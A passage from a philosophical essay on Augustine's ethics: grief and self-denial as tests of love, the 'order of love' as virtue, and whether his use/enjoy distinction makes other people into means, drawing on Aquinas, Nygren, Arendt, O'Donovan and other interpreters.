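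In *Of True Religion*, Augustine came close to this position. Cohoe quotes his claim there that nobody's death makes the just man sorrowful. Such a man may feel enough at another person's distress to help, but he does not let the feeling disturb his own well-being. By that standard, anyone who mourns a friend has failed the test.

Augustine no longer held this view by the time he wrote book 14, more than twenty years later. There he argues that a person's emotions are right if his love is right, and that good people fear, desire, grieve and rejoice. Paul grieved continually over the Israelites who had not accepted Christ. Christ himself wept before raising Lazarus from the dead, and no Christian could accuse him of disordered love. Augustine adds that in this life people can free themselves from pain only by becoming numb in mind and body. He concedes that grief is a sign of human weakness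 and will have no place in the life to come. He says that people often weep against their will, but that they may be overcome by a praiseworthy love.

This change makes the test of loss much less decisive. Someone who loses a friend without grieving may have loved him in the right way, or may not have cared about him. Augustine now thinks that people who pride themselves on feeling nothing have lost their humanity without gaining any real peace. A man who grieves can conclude that he loved his friend, but he still has to find out whether he loved him in the right way.

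Augustine's response to the death of his mother, Monica, in 387 suggests how a person might tell. He held back his tears at first but later let himself weep. Nussbaum notes that he took his stubborn grief as evidence of how tightly habit held him. In *The Conversion of Grief in the Confessions*, Boersma (2025) argues that Augustine made his accounts of Monica's death and the earlier death of a friend similar to bring out the differences, and that by the time Monica died he had learned to grieve with hope.

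If Boersma is right, a person should look less at how much he grieves than at whether he still has something to hope for. After his friend's death, Augustine found everything else repulsive and could not turn to God. When he told his soul to hope in God, it refused, and he says it was right to refuse, because the god he then believed in was imaginary, while his friend had been a real man and better than that god. So even in his grief he judged correctly between the two, and his trouble was that he knew of nothing greater.

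Some modern critics think Augustine remained too suspicious of grief. Wolterstorff (2010), in *Suffering love*, begins with Augustine's mourning for his friend and finds him most appealing there, but dislikes the attitude Augustine later took towards that mourning. In a passage that Boersma quotes, Wolterstorff says this attitude affected Augustine's whole view of the place of suffering in human life and helped convince him that God feels no sorrow.

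Nussbaum credits Augustine with restoring emotions that the Platonists had tried to leave behind, but she thinks he approved of them only on a narrow condition. On her reading, his good Christian pities people because they are far from salvation, and does not treat hunger or bereavement as bad in itself. Cohoe replies that she has this backwards. He argues that the early Augustine had to make light of worldly losses because he hoped to be happy in this life. Once he postponed happiness to the next life, Augustine could admit that illness and the death of friends are real losses in this one. Cohoe points out that book 19 of *The City of God* catalogues such miseries at length, which would make little sense if they had no bearing on happiness.

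Most of the examples in Augustine's chapter on the emotions fit Nussbaum's reading, because they concern sin and salvation. Christ's tears for Lazarus are harder to reconcile with it, and Augustine does not explain them there. Cohoe has the stronger case on the late works as a whole. If he is right, a mourner may be seeing his situation accurately, and should not take the pain as proof of a fault.

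Cholbi (2017), in *Finding the Good in Grief*, also draws on the *Confessions*. He argues that we grieve for people whose relationships with us help to make us who we are, and that we can learn a great deal about ourselves by grieving. This agrees with Augustine's remark that he had lost half of himself. Like Augustine, Cholbi thinks people discover through loss what they care about, but he doesn't assume they will discover they cared too much.

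### Going without

The tenth book of the *Confessions* contains a more practical test than losing a friend or a city, which nobody can arrange in order to examine his own motives. A person can give something up for a time, or wait until it happens to be missing, and ask himself how much he minds. Augustine says that he can judge in this way how far he has mastered bodily pleasure and idle curiosity. The method also suits riches, which people want for the sake of pleasure, curiosity or the admiration of others. Someone who cannot tell whether he cares about his money while he has it can find out by giving it away.

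A short fast is weaker evidence than a lasting sacrifice, since the person fasting knows he will soon eat again. Praise is the hardest case for Augustine because he cannot give it up. People rightly praise a good life, so to go without praise he would have to live so badly that everyone who knew him detested him, which he calls madness. As a bishop he also needed people's respect to do his work, and he feared that he might come to enjoy their love in place of God.

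He therefore tests himself in other ways. He imagines a choice between being mad or completely mistaken while everyone praises him, and being sure of the truth while everyone blames him. He has no doubt he would choose the truth. This shows that he ranks truth above praise, or at least that he believes he does. But praise still adds to his happiness and blame still reduces it, and he wishes they did not.

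Augustine then considers an excuse for enjoying praise. God has commanded him to love his neighbour, so when someone praises him intelligently, perhaps he is simply pleased that his neighbour has good judgment. He distrusts this explanation because he may only like it when other people share his good opinion of himself. He tests it by comparing unjust criticism of himself with unjust criticism of someone else. The critic is equally mistaken in both cases, so if he is really concerned for his neighbour, both should upset him equally. He finds that he minds more when he is the target.

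This is the most ingenious test in the book, because he can run it without giving anything up. He keeps the supposed end the same, changes only his own part, and sees whether his feelings change. They do, which is strong evidence against his excuse, though he may still care about his neighbour as well.

Augustine could also have gone without praise in part, by doing some good in secret and noticing whether he was just as willing to do it. He does not discuss this test here. He could have learned something from it about his almsgiving, but not about his preaching, which he had to do in public. The test also would not detect another fault he describes, that of people who do not care what others think of them but are very pleased with themselves.

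### Why the examination is never complete

Augustine does not trust the result of a test even when he passes it. He says that pleasant smells do not trouble him much. He doesn't look for them when they are absent or refuse them when they are present, and he is always ready to do without them. But he adds that he may be deceiving himself, because what is in the mind mostly stays hidden until experience reveals it, and he knows only the experiences he has had. By the same reasoning, a man who easily gave up a small income might still have clung to a large one.

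Augustine also thinks that nobody should feel secure in this life, because someone who has become better can become worse again. So a man might learn little about himself at fifty from a test he passed at forty. Failing a test is firmer evidence, since a man who cannot bear to be without a thing is plainly attached to it. But he may still have to work out whether he wants it for its own sake or badly needs it for something else.

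Self-examination can also lead to pride. A man who finds that he despises empty praise may be proud of despising it, and Augustine remarks that such a man does not really despise it. A man who examines himself also stands to gain from what he concludes, as Augustine had noticed when he was glad not to know how much food he needed.

When Augustine asks whether praise pleases him for his neighbour's sake, he answers, "I truly do not know", and says that God knows him better in this respect than he knows himself. He asks God to show him what he is like, so that he can confess his weaknesses to his fellow Christians and they can pray for him. Someone who does not pray could still ask his friends what he is like. They have less reason to accept his excuses, though they can see his actions more easily than his purposes.

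## What is the order of love, and why does Augustine call it virtue?

In book 15 of *The City of God*, Augustine briefly defines virtue as "the order of love" (*ordo amoris*). A person has this order if he loves each thing in the way and to the degree it deserves.

The definition comes at the end of Augustine's comment on a story in Genesis, in which the "sons of God" marry the beautiful "daughters of men". He takes the sons of God to be devout men who gave up their way of life to win these women. He calls beauty a gift of God, though a lower one, which God gives even to the wicked so that good people will not think it a great good. The men went wrong by preferring beauty to God, as a miser does by preferring gold to justice. Every created thing is good, but people can love it well or badly.

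Augustine adds that nobody can love God badly, as long as he loves God himself and not something else in God's place. This excludes people like Cain, who worshipped the right God but withheld himself from God. Augustine also says that people should love love itself in an orderly way, by which he seems to mean that they should value the kind of love that makes them live well.

### Six ways to love wrongly

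In *On Christian Doctrine*, Augustine says that a just and holy man judges things without prejudice and also keeps his affections under control. The young teacher in Milan already met the first condition, since he knew which life was better, but his affections had not followed. Augustine then lists the ways in which affections can go wrong. He runs them together in one long sentence, but they are distinct errors, and everyday examples are easy to find:

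1. Loving what one ought not to love. A boy admires a gangster for his cruelty.
2. Failing to love what one ought to love. A landlord does not care at all whether his tenants freeze.
3. Loving a thing too much. A collector is fonder of his paintings than of his children.
4. Loving a thing too little. A woman cares about her brother, but less than she cares about impressing her neighbours.
5. Loving two things equally when they differ in worth. A father minds a scratch on his car as much as a cut on his son's leg.
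6. Loving two things unequally when they deserve the same love. A doctor feels more for his rich patients than for poor ones who are just as ill.

Loving too much and loving too little are hard to separate, because Augustine compares each love only with other loves. The collector loves his paintings too much in the sense that he loves them more than his children. Nothing in the list would condemn a man who loved everything weakly but in the right proportions. For love of God, at least, Augustine had already ruled this out in 388, in *Of the Morals of the Catholic Church*, a work against the Manicheans. There he cites the Gospel command to love God with one's whole heart, soul and mind, and says that it is dangerous to fall short of this and impossible to go beyond it.

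If people can love every created thing well, it is also unclear what belongs under the first error. The best candidates are things like cruelty, which Augustine did not count among the things God made. In the same chapter as the list, he says that nobody should love a sinner as a sinner, but everyone should love every man as a man. The boy may therefore love the gangster, but he is wrong to love the gangster's cruelty.

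### What people should love

Someone could accept this list and still rank things differently from Augustine. He begins his own ranking a few chapters earlier, where he names four kinds of things that people should love: what is above them (God), themselves, what is on their own level (other people and angels), and what is beneath them (their own bodies).

In *On Christian Teaching*, Augustine says that people should love a useful thing only if it shares their relation to God, as another person does, or depends on them to receive God's goodness, as the body does. They should use other things, such as money, food and carriages, without loving them. The martyrs, for example, used their persecutors' wickedness to win God's favour, but they did not love it. This view is stricter than the one in *The City of God*, written about twenty years later, where he says a person can love any created thing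 rightly. By the later standard, a collector may love his paintings, provided he loves his children more.

Augustine thinks that people need commandments to love God and their neighbour, but none to love themselves or their bodies, because they do both however far they stray from the truth, though people who starve or injure themselves look like exceptions. But he does not think that everyone loves himself well. A soul that turns away from God wants to be its own master, and then to rule other people, who are its equals. It demands obedience from what is beneath it while refusing to obey what is above it. Augustine says such self-love would be better called hatred, because it leaves the soul weak and miserable.

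Augustine also says that people should love God more than themselves, and another person more than their own body. Another person can join them in enjoying God, whereas the body lives only through the soul and cannot itself enjoy God. Aquinas later accepted this ranking, but he held that charity does not normally oblige a man to risk his body for his neighbour's welfare. He thought a man who volunteers to do so shows perfect charity.

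### Rank and usefulness

In book 11 of *The City of God*, Augustine contrasts a thing's rank in nature with its usefulness to someone. The natural ranking is the one from *On Christian Doctrine*, which rises from lifeless things to minds, and here he adds that angels stand above human beings. People seldom follow this ranking when they shop, and anyone would rather have bread in the house than mice, and gold than fleas. First Things' *Hierarchies, Nature and Use* notes that the order of usefulness is often the reverse of the order of nature. Usefulness also varies with what each person needs or finds pleasant, while natural rank stays the same.

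Augustine is not surprised that people prefer bread to mice, and he does not blame them. A hungry man who buys a loaf is not judging what a mouse is worth. People go wrong when they treat usefulness as worth. Augustine says some of them would abolish whole kinds of creatures if they could, either because they do not know the creatures' place in nature or because they put their own convenience first.

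In Augustine's most disturbing examples, people often pay more for a horse than for a slave, and more for a jewel than for a maid, although he ranks human nature far above both. He mentions this only to show how far price can depart from rank, and does not call for an end to the slave trade. In book 19, he says that God gave human beings rule over animals and not over one another, but he also regards slavery as a just result of sin. Many readers will think he should have drawn a stronger conclusion from his own ranking.

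At the end of the chapter, Augustine says that good men are worth more than bad angels by the scale of justice, even though angels rank higher by nature. He thinks that what rational creatures will and love counts for a great deal. He does not explain how to combine this scale with the natural one, or how it fits with his command to love every man as a man. Perhaps he would say that the gangster and the saint have an equal claim to love as human beings, and that the saint also deserves admiration.

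### Why love should count as virtue

Ancient philosophers usually thought of virtue as a kind of wisdom, or at least as depending on it. Kent's *Augustine's ethics* (2006) contrasts them with Augustine, who founded virtue on love and regarded it as a gift from God. He gave two arguments for connecting virtue with love, both in his early work against the Manicheans.

One of Augustine's arguments starts from the idea that virtue perfects the soul. He asks what the soul follows to become virtuous. It cannot follow itself, because it is still foolish and would only arrive at folly. It cannot follow its own virtue, which does not yet exist. It might follow a wise man, but it could lose him against its will. Only God is left, and people follow God by loving him. This argument is not very convincing, because an apprentice can aim at a skill he does not yet have, and a student can learn from a teacher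 who later dies.

The other argument starts from three people who, Augustine says, cannot be happy: one does not have what he loves, another has what he loves but is harmed by it, and a third has a perfect good but does not love it. Better luck would help only the first, because the other two will stay unhappy until they love something different. If happiness depends on virtue, as the ancient moralists thought, then virtue must include loving the right things. This argument works even for someone who disagrees with Augustine about what the right things are.

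Greek and Roman writers commonly named four chief virtues: temperance, fortitude, justice and prudence. Augustine redefines each as a form of love for God. Temperance is love that keeps itself whole for God, and fortitude is love that readily bears everything for God's sake. Justice is love that serves God alone and therefore rules well whatever is subject to human beings. Prudence is love that distinguishes what helps it towards God from what might hinder it.

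Augustine first states these definitions without mentioning God, and in that form most of them fit any strong attachment. A miser, for example, gives up pleasures for his gold, puts up with cold and ridicule, and knows exactly what will increase his hoard. Augustine therefore adds that the love must be for God, which raises the question of whether people who do not love God have any real virtue.

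Prudence fits the scheme least well. A mother may love her sick child as she should and still choose the wrong medicine, because she can love the child without knowing what medicines do. Augustine seems to have seen this, since his description of the just man separately requires unprejudiced judgment. Justice is also difficult, because his definition covers people in authority, but a fair bargain between equals does not seem to involve ruling anything. He could reply that someone who serves God will not want to dominate his equals, and that cheating a man is one way of dominating him.

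The definition also leaves open how far a virtuous person behaves differently from anyone else. Chambers says many historians of political thought assume that, for Augustine, only people who love God will reliably tell the truth, help the poor and treat others fairly. Joseph Wang Tch'ang-Tche, who wrote a study of Augustine's views on pagan virtue, held that a pagan could do all this as consistently as a Christian and differ only in what he loved. Chambers agrees with Wang that the two need not differ in their social and political lives. If so, good conduct would be poor evidence of good love, which would help explain why Augustine found his own motives so hard to check.

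In his reply to the Stoics, Augustine judges people's emotions by the love behind them. He gives his reason earlier in book 14 of *The City of God*, where he explains four emotions as states of love. Desire is love longing to have its object, and joy is love that has and enjoys it. Fear is love fleeing whatever is opposed to it, and sadness is what love feels when such a thing has happened. A miser, for example, longs for gold, gloats over it, dreads thieves and mourns every loss. His dread can't be cured on its own while he still loves gold as he does.

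Some of Augustine's contemporaries used *dilectio* for good love and *amor* for bad love. Augustine replies that the Bible uses both words for both kinds. Jesus uses one verb the first two times he asks Peter whether he loves him and the other verb the third time, and he means the same thing each time. Calling a feeling love therefore doesn't show whether it is good.

But right love may not be enough to make an emotion right. A father who loves his daughter exactly as he should may still panic over a harmless cold, and sound medical advice would help him more than learning to love her better. Aquinas gave the passions more attention in their own right than Augustine did, and asked how they could come to follow reason.

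### Choosing whom to help

Augustine says that people should love everyone equally. Since they cannot do good to everyone, they should give special regard to those whom time, place or circumstance has brought close to them. He rejects the idea that an order of love requires people to rank their neighbours and help the most deserving first.

Augustine explains this with the example of a man who has plenty of something and ought to give it to someone who has none, but can give it to only one person. If two people come to him and neither has a greater claim through need or relationship, the fairest thing he can do is draw lots. Augustine says that people should treat nearness as a sort of lot that has already picked whom they are to help. A man looks after the person next door because he lives nearby, and need not think him worth more than a stranger.

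Unlike a real lottery, nearness does not give everyone the same chance. Rich people tend to live near other rich people, so a hungry man in a poor town has fewer neighbours with anything to spare. Stephen Pope (2026), in *Revisiting the Ordo Amoris*, finds a partial remedy in Augustine's example, where need counts as well as connection. If one of the two people had been starving, the man should presumably have helped that person without drawing lots. Pope also quotes a homily in which Augustine compares love to a fire that seizes what is nearby before spreading farther.

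Aquinas worked out the ranking of persons in much more detail, devoting thirteen articles of his *Summa Theologiae* to the order of charity. He asks, among other things, whether a man should love his wife more than his parents, and whether the order will last in heaven. He reconciles this ranking with Augustine's statement that people should love everyone equally by distinguishing the good they wish for someone from the intensity with which they wish it. They should wish everyone the same kind of good, eternal happiness, but they may wish it more intensely for some than for others.

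The distinction lets Aquinas give weight to both goodness and closeness. As Stephen Pope explains, people should wish a greater good to someone who is holier, but they naturally wish good more intensely to those close to them. There are several kinds of closeness, so relatives come first in family matters, fellow citizens in civic matters, and fellow soldiers on the battlefield. The Catholic Treasury Network summarises Aquinas's answer about wives as saying that a man loves his wife more intensely and his parents with greater reverence.

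Relatives do not always come first when someone needs help. Aquinas says that a man should provide for himself and his dependants, then relieve others with what is left. But he allows that a stranger who is much holier, in greater want or more useful to the community may come before someone only loosely connected to the giver and not in urgent need. He also compares love to a furnace, which shows its strength by heating distant things, though it heats near things more.

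In January 2025 the US vice president, J. D. Vance, invoked the order of love to defend strict limits on immigration. He told Fox News that Christians love their family first, then their neighbour, their community and fellow citizens, and only then prioritise the rest of the world. Pope Francis replied in February, in the Vatican's *Letter of the Holy Father* (2025) to the American bishops, that Christian love "is not a concentric expansion of interests", and cited the Good Samaritan as an example. James Orr, who defended Vance, had read the same parable as a duty to care for people within one's practical reach. Stephen Pope accepts that people have special duties to those close to them, but objects that there is always more to do for one's own family and country, so Vance's ordering would let people ignore strangers for ever. He has good grounds for saying that Augustine and Aquinas let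 urgent need outweigh closeness. His claim that rich states owe help to poor foreigners depends more on modern Catholic teaching, since both men wrote mainly about what individuals should do with their own goods.

### A division in two and a scale

Whether someone enjoys or uses a thing depends on the end for which he loves it. The order of love also covers how much he loves it compared with other things, so it has many degrees rather than only two categories. *Love and Do What You Want* (2021), an article on Augustine's ethics, describes the order of love and the distinction between enjoying and using as parallel but not identical, because Augustine does not use "enjoy" as another word for "love".

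A person can enjoy and use the right things but love them in the wrong order, and the reverse is also possible. Imagine a bishop who loves God for his own sake and refers everything else to God, but cares more about the silver on his altar than about the hungry people outside. He does not enjoy anything he ought to use, yet his love is out of order. Now imagine a man who loves God most, his neighbours next and his garden least, but loves the garden purely for itself and finds part of his happiness there. He has ranked them correctly, but by the strict standard of *On Christian Doctrine* he is enjoying something he ought to use.

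The two requirements overlap when it comes to loving God most. In a homily that *Love and Do What You Want* discusses, Augustine imagines a bride who loves her wedding ring more than the man who gave it to her. If she loved the ring only for his sake, she could hardly love it more than him. In the same way, someone who refers everything to God will not love anything more than God, but he still has to work out how much to love everything else.

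Augustine ranks a neighbour above one's own body because of what the neighbour can share in, not because of how much the neighbour helps. If the order of love depended on usefulness for reaching God, an inspiring book might deserve more love than a tiresome neighbour.

Chambers offers a way to allow for such a ranking. In her account, the Stoics thought health was worth seeking for its own sake but not necessary for happiness. People naturally want health for themselves and their families, and by reasoning they come to see that a stranger's health matters in the same way. She argues that Augustine also recognised many goods with worth of their own, but only one highest good that makes people happy. *Augustine's Definitions of Virtue* (2023), a later chapter of her book, connects his definitions of virtue and vice with two Greek ideas of love, *eros* and *philia*. Chambers explains *eros*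 as passionate love for whatever a person thinks he needs for happiness.

On this view, people can love other things for their own worth, as the owner of the dead friend's watch does, as long as they seek their happiness only in God. The collector would go wrong as soon as he thought he could not be happy without his paintings, even if he loved his children more. This fits *The City of God*, which allows people to love any created thing in its proper place. It is harder to reconcile with *On Christian Doctrine*, where Augustine tells people to love all things with reference to God. To hold both views, he would have to accept that someone can love a thing for its own worth and also refer it to God.

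## Does the distinction turn other people into means?

People are more likely to object to loving a person for God's sake than to loving a garden that way. If we should enjoy only God and use everything else, then a man should apparently use his wife, his children and the beggar at his door. For Augustine, a Christian hopes to be happy in God, so when he feeds the beggar, he seems to be working towards his own salvation, and any other hungry man would have served that purpose equally well.

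Modern readers often put this objection in Kant's terms, since he held that nobody may treat a person merely as a means. An article in The Living Church gives the example of a toaster, whose owner cares about it only because he wants toast again tomorrow. Augustine's picture of life as a journey seems to strengthen the objection, since travellers leave the carriage behind when they get home. Stewart-Kroeker (2014), in *Resisting Idolatry and Instrumentalisation in Loving the Neighbour*, observes that Augustine was more afraid of the opposite mistake, loving a human being as though that person were God.

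### Nygren and Arendt

Anders Nygren, a Swedish Lutheran theologian, prompted much of the modern criticism with *Agape and Eros*, whose first part appeared in 1930. He distinguished between two kinds of love, *agape* and *eros*. *Agape* is the love God gives freely to sinners, regardless of what they deserve. *Eros* is the longing Plato described, in which a soul feels its own lack and climbs towards whatever will fill it. Nygren thought that Augustine tried to combine the two in his idea of charity, and that the longing for happiness dominated. On this view, a Christian who loves God because God will satisfy him is seeking his own good, even when he loves his neighbour for God's sake.

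Nygren assumes that a love which starts from the wish to be happy stays selfish, whatever it goes on to love. Whether he is right depends partly on whether Augustine's Christian wants God or only the joy of having him. Nygren's own standard, a love that takes no account of what a person is like, is also awkward, because someone who loved this way would be just as generous to anybody else. His neighbour could still complain of not being loved as a particular person.

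The political philosopher Hannah Arendt made a similar complaint about Augustine in her 1929 doctoral thesis. Grumett (2020), in *Love for the World in Hannah Arendt's Augustinian Politics*, explains that on her reading, neighbour-love isolates the person who feels it. His standing comes from God, who loves him as a creature, and not from any direct tie with another human being. Arendt wrote that the Christian loves his neighbour "in sublime indifference" to who or what the neighbour is. *Augustine Revisited*, a review of her book in First Things, describes this love as detached, abstract and conditional.

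Nygren and Arendt make nearly opposite criticisms. Nygren thinks Augustine's Christian wants too much for himself, while Arendt thinks he wants nothing from his neighbour and hardly notices him. Augustine gives Arendt some support in *On Christian Doctrine*, where he explains that Christians can love their enemies because no enemy can take away the God they love. They therefore do not fear their enemies and are free to pity them, though this pity may seem rather cold to the enemy.

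According to First Things, Arendt found a warmer bond elsewhere in Augustine's work, in everyone's descent from Adam, which makes people equals with the same sinful past. But since everyone shares this ancestry, it gives us a reason to love people in general, but no special reason to love any particular person.

### Augustine's own answer

In *On Christian Doctrine*, Augustine calls it an important question whether people should enjoy one another, use one another, or do both. God commands them to love one another, but this does not settle whether they should do so for each other's own sake. Augustine answers tentatively ("it seems to me") that they should love one another for the sake of something else, which by his definitions means using one another. He reasons that otherwise they would be looking to each other for a happy life, and the Bible lays a curse on anyone who puts his hope in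 man.

Augustine then applies the same rule to the person who loves, who should love even himself only for God's sake. So nobody else, Augustine says, has a right to be angry if you love him for God's sake too. This fairly answers the charge that the Christian uses his neighbour for himself, since he must refer himself to God in the same way. But it shows only that the Christian treats himself and his neighbour alike. A general who considers his own life as expendable as his soldiers' treats them fairly, but may not love them.

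Augustine draws a comparison from the theatre, a place he disapproved of. A man devoted to an actor loves all the actor's other admirers for the actor's sake, and does all he can to win him more. Augustine thinks Christians should have at least as much feeling for people who love God, or who might come to. The fan's affection for the other admirers is real, but it would presumably fade if he stopped liking the actor.

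A few chapters later, Augustine asks how God loves human beings. If God enjoyed them, he would need some good from them, but he no more needs this than a light needs the gleam of the things it shines on. Augustine concludes that God must use them, admitting that he cannot think of any other way God could love them. Only human beings benefit from this use. First Things' *Uti and Frui* quotes the theologian Levering, who explains that human beings use things to reach their end, whereas God is already his own end and uses things to give them their end.

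Using someone, then, need not mean profiting from him. Augustine grants that we, unlike God, use things in order to enjoy God's goodness. But he adds that when we take pity on a man and care for him, we do it for his advantage, and our own follows "by a sort of natural consequence", since God rewards mercy. This is probably his best reply to the objection, because it makes the helper's reward a result of his kindness and not its purpose. However, the helper knows about the reward and could still act for the sake of it.

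Augustine also allows for enjoying other people. Paul writes to his friend Philemon that he hopes to enjoy him "in the Lord". Augustine thinks that without the last three words, Paul would have been placing his hope of happiness in Philemon. People may enjoy one another in God, and Augustine holds that the highest reward is for all who enjoy God to enjoy one another in this way.

Augustine then takes back some of this. He says that someone who enjoys a man in God enjoys God rather than the man, and that Paul's word for enjoying here is close to "using with delight". When a tired traveller wants to stay with good people or good angels, they refresh him and send him on his way, because they do not want to be anyone's resting place.

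### Did Augustine change his mind?

O'Donovan (1982), in *Usus and Fruitio in Augustine, De doctrina christiana I*, treats these chapters as a failed experiment. Augustine matched the two loves the Gospel commands, of God and of one's neighbour, with two attitudes, enjoying and using, by turning both attitudes into kinds of love. O'Donovan calls this step daring and contentious, and thinks it was a mistake.

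According to Stewart-Kroeker, O'Donovan argues that Augustine had two ideas of use and could not keep them apart. In the first, which depends on rank, a neighbour stands below God and so receives a lesser love, which a person can give while enjoying God. O'Donovan finds nothing offensive in this. In the second, which depends on time, people use things in this life and enjoy God in the next, where they no longer need what they used. O'Donovan thinks Augustine wanted the first idea for love of neighbour, but kept returning to the second because he pictured life as a journey to God. He concludes that Augustine eventually stopped describing love between people as use.

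Some of Augustine's later works support O'Donovan. In book 9 of *On the Trinity*, Augustine says that people should use what is below them for the sake of God, but should enjoy their equals, in God. In book 19 of *The City of God*, he describes the peace of heaven as a fellowship whose members enjoy God and one another in God. In a passage from the same book, which Grumett quotes, Augustine names God, oneself and one's neighbour as the three things a man must love. He says the man will try to see that his neighbour loves God, and will want the neighbour to do the same for him, but he does not mention using anyone.

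Other scholars think O'Donovan exaggerates the change. Raymond Canning, whom Stewart-Kroeker follows, cites the chapter on Cain in *The City of God*, where Augustine still says that good people use the world to enjoy God. But that passage is about the world, not neighbours, so it shows only that Augustine kept the terms "use" and "enjoy".

Augustine's last years provide better evidence against O'Donovan. In about 426, Augustine completed *On Christian Doctrine*, which he had left unfinished. Around the same time, he reviewed his books in the *Retractations* and corrected several small errors in *On Christian Doctrine*, but he did not withdraw what he had said about using one's neighbour. He probably came to prefer "enjoying in God" without deciding that the earlier wording was false. The change would have been small, since the first book already allowed people to enjoy one another in God.

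### What "using" a neighbour could mean

Augustine's claim that people should use one another sounds harsher in English than it did in Latin, because *uti* ("to use") could also mean to be on friendly terms with someone. When Cicero recommended a businessman named Trebonius to a provincial governor, he wrote that he had "used" Trebonius on very close terms for many years, meaning that they were old friends. Augustine may have had this sense in mind when he said, in question 30, that perfected reason uses other rational beings for fellowship. But in *On Christian Doctrine* he does not rely on the friendly sense. He explains that to use a man is to love him for the sake of something else, and a reader can object to that however *uti* is translated.

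The two Latin verbs also belonged to property law. In *The Politics of Usufruct*, Lamb (2025) draws on the Roman right of usufruct, which allowed someone to use another person's property and take its fruits as long as he preserved the property. A widow with a usufruct in an orchard, for example, could pick the apples but not cut down the trees, because the orchard belonged to the heir. Lamb argues that Augustine would probably have known this law, since he managed church property and judged legal cases as a bishop. If so, "using" may have suggested duties of care as well as a right, and a man who uses his neighbour would be looking after someone who belongs to God.

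This comparison suits Augustine's belief that everything belongs to its creator, and it rules out exploitation. It fits his definitions less well, because the widow both uses and enjoys her orchard, whereas Augustine would tell her to use it and enjoy only God. He also does not mention property law when he asks whether people should use one another. Romans could hold a usufruct in slaves, and the duty to preserve the property protected the owner's interest, not the slave's. The comparison is more helpful for thinking about land and public office than about whether a neighbour is loved.

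Baer (1996), in *The Fruit of Charity*, starts from Christ's place in the first book of *On Christian Doctrine*. He argues that when Augustine speaks of using one's neighbour, he is working out a way to describe acts of charity. The order of the chapters supports this reading well. Just before asking how God loves us, Augustine discusses the Good Samaritan and says that our neighbour is anyone we ought to help. He adds that God pities us, and we pity one another, so that we may enjoy God. If God uses people by having mercy on them, then a man who follows God's example uses an injured stranger by dressing his wounds.

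Augustine does not always speak this way. In *Of True Religion*, he had said that we use friends to practise gratitude and enemies to practise patience, which sounds more like training than charity. And when he first asks whether people should use one another, he is asking for whose sake they should love one another. Two men may both stop to help the stranger, one out of pity and the other because he wants to go to heaven. Baer's reading clarifies what Augustine wanted people to do for their neighbours, but it does not distinguish between these motives.

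### Fellow travellers

Stewart-Kroeker defends the image of the journey itself. The carriages and ships in Augustine's story stand for earthly goods, and the people are the exiles who travel in them, so a neighbour is a fellow passenger. She points out that Augustine tells the story as something that happens to "us". This is slight evidence by itself, since preachers often say "we", but she has a better argument from his later remarks about people enjoying one another in God. Travellers leave their carriages behind when they arrive, but their companions arrive with them. This largely answers O'Donovan's worry about means that are left behind.

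Stewart-Kroeker admits that one passage is awkward for her, in which Augustine says that even Christ, as a man, did not want travellers to hold on to him, but to pass along him on their way to God. If they have to pass beyond Christ's human life, it is hard to see why they should not pass beyond their friends. She replies that Christ is both the road and the home, so people who love him use and enjoy the same person at once. That may be true of Christ, but it does not explain how to love a friend who is only human.

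Stewart-Kroeker is more persuasive about what happens when someone enjoys a friend in Augustine's full sense, as the source of his happiness. Her example is the young man who died at Thagaste. When the friend refused to laugh about his baptism, Augustine decided to wait until he was well again, when he "would be able to do what I wished with him". Augustine had loved him more than anything else in his life, yet could not bear him to disagree. She thinks Augustine needed the friend to reflect and confirm his own opinions. Augustine was therefore using him as an instrument even while making an idol of him.

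No human being can supply all of another person's happiness, and being expected to is a burden, as anyone who has had a possessive friend will recognise. But a mother can love her son for his own sake without expecting him to make her happy. She is neither using him nor, in Augustine's full sense, enjoying him, so, like the owner of the dead friend's watch, she does not fit easily into his strict division.

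In *Doxology and Loving Knowledge in Augustine's De doctrina christiana Book 1*, Harrison sees such difficulties as part of Augustine's plan. He took the terms "use" and "enjoy" from classical philosophy, where educated readers would have met them, and set them beside the command to love God and one's neighbour. She argues that he kept the terms because they were so troublesome, so that readers would see how crude they were compared with the command. He ends up with an ordered love in which people enjoy God in and through one another.

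Harrison's reading explains why Augustine qualifies his terms so often in these chapters, but the idea that he set out to discredit them is harder to believe. Near the end of the book, he repeats that people must never rest in anything except God, and he uses the same pair of terms without apology in *The City of God*. Harrison also concedes more to the critics than she perhaps intends. She writes that when a man enjoys his neighbour in God, his delight is "not so much in him as an individual" but in the God who made him, a description Arendt could have accepted while keeping her objection.

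### Is it the neighbour whom one loves?

Augustine's Christian does at least care about his neighbour's good. He wants his neighbour to enjoy God, which is the best thing he wants for himself, and he loses nothing by sharing it. This differs from using a tool, because no one wants a tool to share in the benefit it provides.

A man can want the best for someone, however, and still pay little attention to what that person wants. Augustine came to support imperial laws that pressured the Donatists, members of a rival African church, to join the Catholic one, and he defended this as an act of love. Political Theology's *Love and Violence in Augustine and Arendt* notes how closely he connected love with force. A Donatist might have granted that Augustine sincerely wanted to save him and still have felt, as Kant would have, that Augustine was not treating him as a person with a mind of his own.

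It is harder to say whether someone who loves his neighbour for God's sake loves the neighbour himself. "For the sake of" does not have to mean "as a means to". The owner of the dead friend's watch values it for the friend's sake, without trying to get anything from the friend. In the same way, a man may love his neighbour because God made him and loves him, without any thought of a reward. The neighbour need not be a tool, then, but he may still be loved only as a reminder of someone else, and few people would want a friend to love them that way.

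Augustine can reply that the comparison with the watch understates what a person owes to God. The dead friend did not make the watch, but God made the neighbour and gave him everything good about him, including whatever makes him different from other people. On this view, nobody can see the neighbour as he really is without taking God into account. Augustine may have had something like this in mind in the *Confessions*, where he calls a man happy if he loves God, his friend *in* God, and his enemy *for God's sake*. The friend's own qualities can then be part of the reason for loving him, since they come from God.

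A believer may well find this satisfying, and can say he loves his friend all the more for seeing where the friend's goodness comes from. Someone who does not believe in God will think the friend's kindness or wit was reason enough to love him. Even a believer might wonder whether he would still love his friend if he lost his faith. The man in the theatre would drop his fellow admirers when he tired of the actor, but people who stop believing in God often go on loving their friends much as before. Augustine could say they are still responding to a good that God made, although they no longer know it.

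Augustine had once loved someone in this way himself. He and the young man at Thagaste shared a faith that he later thought false, so he could not have loved his friend for the sake of the God he came to believe in. In the *Confessions*, he says that it was not true friendship, because only God can join true friends, but his description of his grief makes that hard to believe.

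## Is the last end the thing loved or the joy of having it?

Nygren suspected that a Christian who loves God in order to be happy is really seeking his own good. Augustine defined enjoyment as love of a thing for its own sake, which seems to answer Nygren, but he also argued that people should enjoy God alone because they want lasting happiness. A man who loves God for that reason may want the joy most of all, and want God because God supplies it. The joy would then be his last end, the good for which he wants everything else, and God would be the best available means to it.

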